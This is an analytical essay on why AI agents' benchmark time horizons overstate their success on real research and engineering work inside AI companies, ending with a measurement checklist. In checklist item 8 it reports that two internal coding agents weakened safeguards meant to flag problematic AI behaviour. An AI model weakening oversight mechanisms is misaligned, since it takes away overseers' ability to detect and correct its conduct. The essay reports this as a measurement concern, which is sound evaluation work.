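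If both kinds of task had the same range of lengths and October's slope of 0.46, the gap between 79% and 25% would correspond to a 39-fold difference in time horizon. A single horizon for "AI research" therefore obscures large differences between kinds of task, even within one company.

An agent that finishes its work after one correction from a researcher has not failed, though it has not succeeded without intervention either. The claim in Udinmwen's (2026) TechRadar article, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, that agents "fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks" is therefore a misreading.

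### What interventions contribute

In OpenAI's September data, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. If exactly half did, and 35% of all tasks of that length succeeded without help, the total success rate would be 70%. This estimate is rough because the two percentages come from different periods and methods, but it illustrates how much a success rate can depend on whether it includes tasks that needed help.

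Some interventions are evidence of poor planning, but others are not. A researcher might tell an agent that its whole approach is wrong, correct one command, supply a password or approve a finished change. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a case at Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken data pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the repair. Claude had done all the technical work, and asking was the right thing to do. Counting this request the same way as a correction to a failed approach would understate what the agent did.

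People at OpenAI still make most of the large decisions. OpenAI states that people set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. It also sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research activities, which runs from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. High-level planning accounted for a minimal share of the text, but this share would be small even if agents did all the planning, because a plan takes far fewer words than the code that carries it out. Since OpenAI's agents are seldom responsible for high-level planning, their success rates are little evidence of how well they would do it.

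OpenAI says it has reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The low success rates without intervention are compatible with that claim because the definition includes human direction, but they would contradict a claim that agents can do several days of research alone.

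Some evidence points to a larger role for agents. In interviews with OpenAI, researchers credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. They also complained about agents' research judgement and about "AI slop". The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of AI research and development work at Anthropic in August, weighted by human working time, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. A broad prompt leaves more of the planning to the agent, so this measure is more relevant to planning than OpenAI's success rates, but it relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

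### Google's data and Naam's comparison

Google published internal data with Gemini 4 Argon, its latest large model. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated Google's AI research and development from end to end, but that some components of the work are being automated while people remain involved. These findings are consistent because automating one stage speeds up a project only until another stage becomes the bottleneck.

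In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) uses the data from both companies to argue against forecasts based on METR's chart. Naam estimates a model's 80% time horizon from its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. For comparable models, these estimates are 33 times the horizon seen inside OpenAI and 41 times the one seen inside Google. The horizons on the AI 2027 curve are 111 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 114 times Google's.

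Naam also estimates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the most capable model available on 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which puts them at about 12 and 9 minutes. OpenAI's figure is close to the 16 minutes calculated above from its two groups of tasks.

Naam's explanation is that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a machine has to score them, while real work is messier. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI likewise reported that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite. Kwa and colleagues had already found that models did worse on the messier tasks within that suite.

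The dispute is over the size and cause of the gap. Naam lists three objections from critics: the ECI may be the wrong measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and some tasks that researchers delegate may be impossible.

METR's own measurements provide a check on the converted ECI scores. GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of about 39 hours. In earlier models, the 50% horizon was between four and somewhat more than ten times the 80% horizon, so GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon is probably between about four and ten hours. Naam's estimate of 26.7 hours is well above that range, which is a reason to discount the ratios of 133 and 177. The ratio of 33 is more plausible, because with an internal horizon of 12 minutes it implies a benchmark horizon of 6.6 hours, which is within the range. Using METR's results instead of the ECI therefore reduces Naam's largest ratios but still leaves a large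 gap between the benchmark and internal horizons.

Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which has published less detail than OpenAI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) can't supply the missing data, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR did publish an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate.

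Another developer's lead over OpenAI could explain why the best model outperforms the agents inside OpenAI, but not why OpenAI's own models do so much better on benchmarks than on work inside the company. To account for a 33-fold difference, the lead would also have to be about five doublings, or a year and a half of progress at one doubling every 3.6 months. A lead that large on software tasks is hard to reconcile with METR's November results, in which GPT-6 Astra and other recent models have about the same time horizon.

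**Impossible tasks.** A researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault that lies in another team's system, or to make an experiment work when the idea behind it is wrong. No agent can succeed at such tasks. METR removes them from its suite when it finds them.

Impossible tasks in delegated work, like faulty tasks in a test suite, affect high success levels most. If 21% of delegated tasks at every length were impossible, the 80% horizon would be zero. A smaller share of impossible tasks among long ones also distorts the curve. The table below shows OpenAI's October figures recalculated to exclude an assumed share of impossible tasks from both groups.

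| Impossible tasks | Success, 2 to 4 hours | Success, 4 to 8 hours | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 35% | 2.2 h | 16 min |
| 15% | 54% | 41% | 3.5 h | 34 min |
| 30% | 66% | 50% | 5.7 h | 77 min |

If 30% of the tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon would be almost five times as long, and a 33-fold gap would shrink to about sevenfold. Impossible tasks could therefore account for much of the gap, but only if researchers often assign them. OpenAI could estimate how often they do by having people attempt a sample of the failed tasks.

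### Whose time the two horizons measure

A difference in the human times could explain even more. METR times people who have never seen the code, while OpenAI's classifier may be estimating how long a task would take one of OpenAI's own researchers, who already knows the code and the experiment.

On METR's own code, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as insiders. If the same were true at OpenAI, a task that takes one of its researchers 12 minutes would take a newcomer between 1 and 3.6 hours. The 33-fold gap would then fall to between about twofold and sevenfold, without any change in what the agents can do.

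That ratio is only a rough guide, and OpenAI's estimates may not all assume an experienced insider. But the comparison is misleading unless both horizons are based on how long the same kind of person takes. Other errors in the human times have a smaller effect. The factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler calculated for systematic errors would account for a quarter of the gap on a logarithmic scale.

Unfamiliarity, impossible tasks and timing errors could together explain the whole gap, but nobody has measured any of them at OpenAI. Naam is still right that a company can't take a time horizon from METR's chart and expect its agents to complete its own tasks of that length. This is true whether the agents lack ability or only the knowledge that colleagues have.

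### How the choice of tasks affects success rates

METR tests successive models on the same tasks, whereas people at work choose tasks based on what they think the newest agents can do. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, analysed use of Codex by people inside and outside OpenAI in the first half of 2026. The share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold.

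Grouping tasks by length corrects for part of the change in what researchers delegate, but two four-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. As researchers trust agents more, they may hand over less familiar problems and give shorter instructions. Success rates would then rise more slowly than the agents' ability, or fall. Researchers may also learn which tasks suit an agent and keep the rest for themselves, which would make success rates rise faster than ability.

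Suppose that half of an agent's tasks involve monitoring, where it succeeds 79% of the time, and half involve serving code, where it succeeds 25% of the time. Its overall success rate is 52%. If researchers then give it more serving code tasks, so that monitoring falls to a quarter of the total, the overall rate drops to 39% even though the agent has not changed. EconoTimes notes that OpenAI warned of this effect in its own figures. The doubling from 23% to 46% is therefore good evidence that delegation now works more often, but weaker evidence of how much the models improved.

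The way people use agents can also affect the count. By October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers had, on average, at least four agents running at once at their daily peak. A researcher who gives the same problem to four agents and keeps the best answer may be entirely satisfied, but a count of sessions could record one success and three failures.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes can also skew the measured success rate. Suppose the classifier can judge 70 tasks out of 100 and finds that agents succeeded at 46% of them, or 32. The true success rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%, depending on how many of the other 30 succeeded. Uncertain outcomes are probably most common in exploratory work, where neither a test nor a clear reply from the researcher shows whether the agent succeeded. If so, OpenAI's September data, like METR's suite, overrepresents tasks that are easy to check.

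To tell whether success rates changed because the agents improved or because the tasks differed, a company could save a sample of real requests, with the files as they were at the time, and give the same sample to each new model. These tests would not include the researchers' interventions.

### Work that no quick test can check

METR included some tasks of this kind in Kinniment and colleagues' November update. In one, models designed evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Someone who designs an evaluation has to decide which ability matters and how to measure it, and often learns only much later whether the design was any good. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

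Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". A design may therefore meet METR's minimum standard and still not be worth using. The grades suggest that models are improving at the task, but two grades a year apart can't establish a growth rate.

Designing an evaluation takes planning because later stages depend on earlier ones. The choice of what to measure determines which tasks and scoring rules make sense. A poor design could result from poor planning or poor judgement. Scoring an argument takes little planning, so weak results on it suggest a separate weakness in judging quality. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks and welcomed METR's move towards them.

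Tests check only part of what people want from code. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* reports that maintainers rejected half of the SWE-bench changes that passed the tests. But an agent can often correct poor quality or broken conventions after a reviewer points them out, so a rejected change is weaker evidence of poor planning than a program whose parts don't work together.

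Rejections still greatly reduce time horizons. If maintainers rejected half of the passing work at every length, every agent's 80% horizon for accepted work would be zero. That overstates the problem, because maintainers also reject changes written by people. In a fair comparison, the same maintainers would review changes from both agents and people without knowing who wrote them.

Late checks are especially harmful when later work builds on earlier results. On 6 October, OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model, including formal versions of many of the proofs. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day, after a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. OpenAI revised 14 others the same day. In a software project with visible tests, an agent might have found such an error before building on it.

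### Two supervised rewrites

During 2026, engineers used agents to rewrite some very large programs. Each project had an engineer in charge and an existing program to copy, so these projects don't prove that agents can manage months of work, though people often cite them as proof.

Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, described one delegated project in the July 2026 post *Rewriting Bun in Rust*. Bun is a tool that runs JavaScript programs. Claude ported its roughly 535,000 lines of code from Zig, a less common programming language, to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had bought Bun in December 2025, so the account comes from a company with an interest in the result.

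Most of the plan came from the original program, which determined what the new version had to do and was already divided into parts that could be ported in order. People decided to port it and chose Rust. Bun also had an unusually good way to check the result. Many of its tests are JavaScript or TypeScript programs that Bun itself runs, so the same tests can work on both the Zig and Rust versions.

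That check was essential because the port covered almost 49,000 lines of the original a day, or more than one line a second in a 12-hour working day. No engineer could have read the work closely at that rate, so the supervisor must have relied on tests and other automatic checks for most of it. The project is strong evidence that agents can carry out and repair a huge number of steps when they have a reference to work from and fast feedback. Bun is more than seven times the size of BioFabric, the program that agents had to port alone in SWE-Marathon.

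The port is weaker evidence of planning. Claude must have made many smaller plans, because Zig and Rust manage memory differently and a line-by-line translation would often not work. But a supervisor who notices on the second day that an approach is failing can prevent nine days of wasted work. To judge Claude's own planning, we would need to know how many such corrections the engineer made and what they changed.

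GitHub's rebuild of the software that runs its Copilot agent was slower and larger. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, published by the newsletter Engineer's Codex in November 2026, reports that the rebuild took about three and a half months and produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust. One engineer led most of the work with a team's support. The AI bill was about $120,000, or 15 cents a line. The engineer estimated that the project would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

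If that team had five people, the work would have taken 10,000 to 20,000 hours, using METR's figure of 167 hours a month. An agent with a 39-hour horizon and a slope of 0.4 would have about a 4% chance of completing a 10,000-hour task alone, if the curve continued that far. The project's success doesn't show that its agents had a 10,000-hour horizon, because they did not work alone.

A good engineer can divide a task of that size into several hundred tasks of a week or less. If an agent fails at one of them, the engineer can try again, divide it further or do it themselves. The engineer supplies the plan for the whole project, so the agents need to plan only within each part. GitHub could also compare the new software with the old version, although matching the old version's behaviour would not show whether the new code was easy to maintain.

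The Copilot project lasted long enough for early design decisions to cause trouble later, so it could have been a better test of planning than the port of Bun. But the engineer who directed it was there throughout to notice such trouble. Both projects show that agents can greatly reduce the labour of a rewrite, but not whether an agent could have chosen the design, divided up the work and changed course without an engineer.

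A more informative experiment would give several agents the same program to rewrite and vary the engineer's help. One agent could receive a full plan, another only the goal, and a third the goal and an engineer who answers questions but never volunteers advice. If the agent with only the goal did almost as well as the one with the full plan, its planning would be good enough for the task.

### A checklist for comparing a test with a workplace

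1. Compare the same model at the same success level. A 50% horizon from a test will look far better than an 80% horizon from an office, even if the agent performs identically in both.
2. Find out whose time each horizon measures. Have a few insiders and a few newcomers do some of the delegated tasks, then express both horizons in the time of the same group.
3. Ask who chose the tasks and whether their choices changed. Give old and new models the same saved sample of requests before attributing a higher success rate to better models.
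4. Report success with and without intervention, and record what each intervention supplied. Permission, a missing fact, a corrected command and a new plan say very different things about an agent.
5. Count the tasks with unclear outcomes and estimate how many were impossible. Calculate the success rate under the best and worst assumptions about them.
6. Apply the workplace's standard to the test. If a manager or maintainer must accept the work, have them review some of the submissions that passed, along with work by people.
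7. Separate kinds of work before averaging. An agent that monitors well and writes serving code badly has no single success rate that will help someone decide what to delegate.
8. Look for damage as well as unfinished work. EconoTimes reports that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards that were meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, which a record of completed tasks could miss.
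9. Identify who made the plan and who revised it. For a sample of tasks, give the agent only the goal and record whether it revises its plan before anyone steps in.
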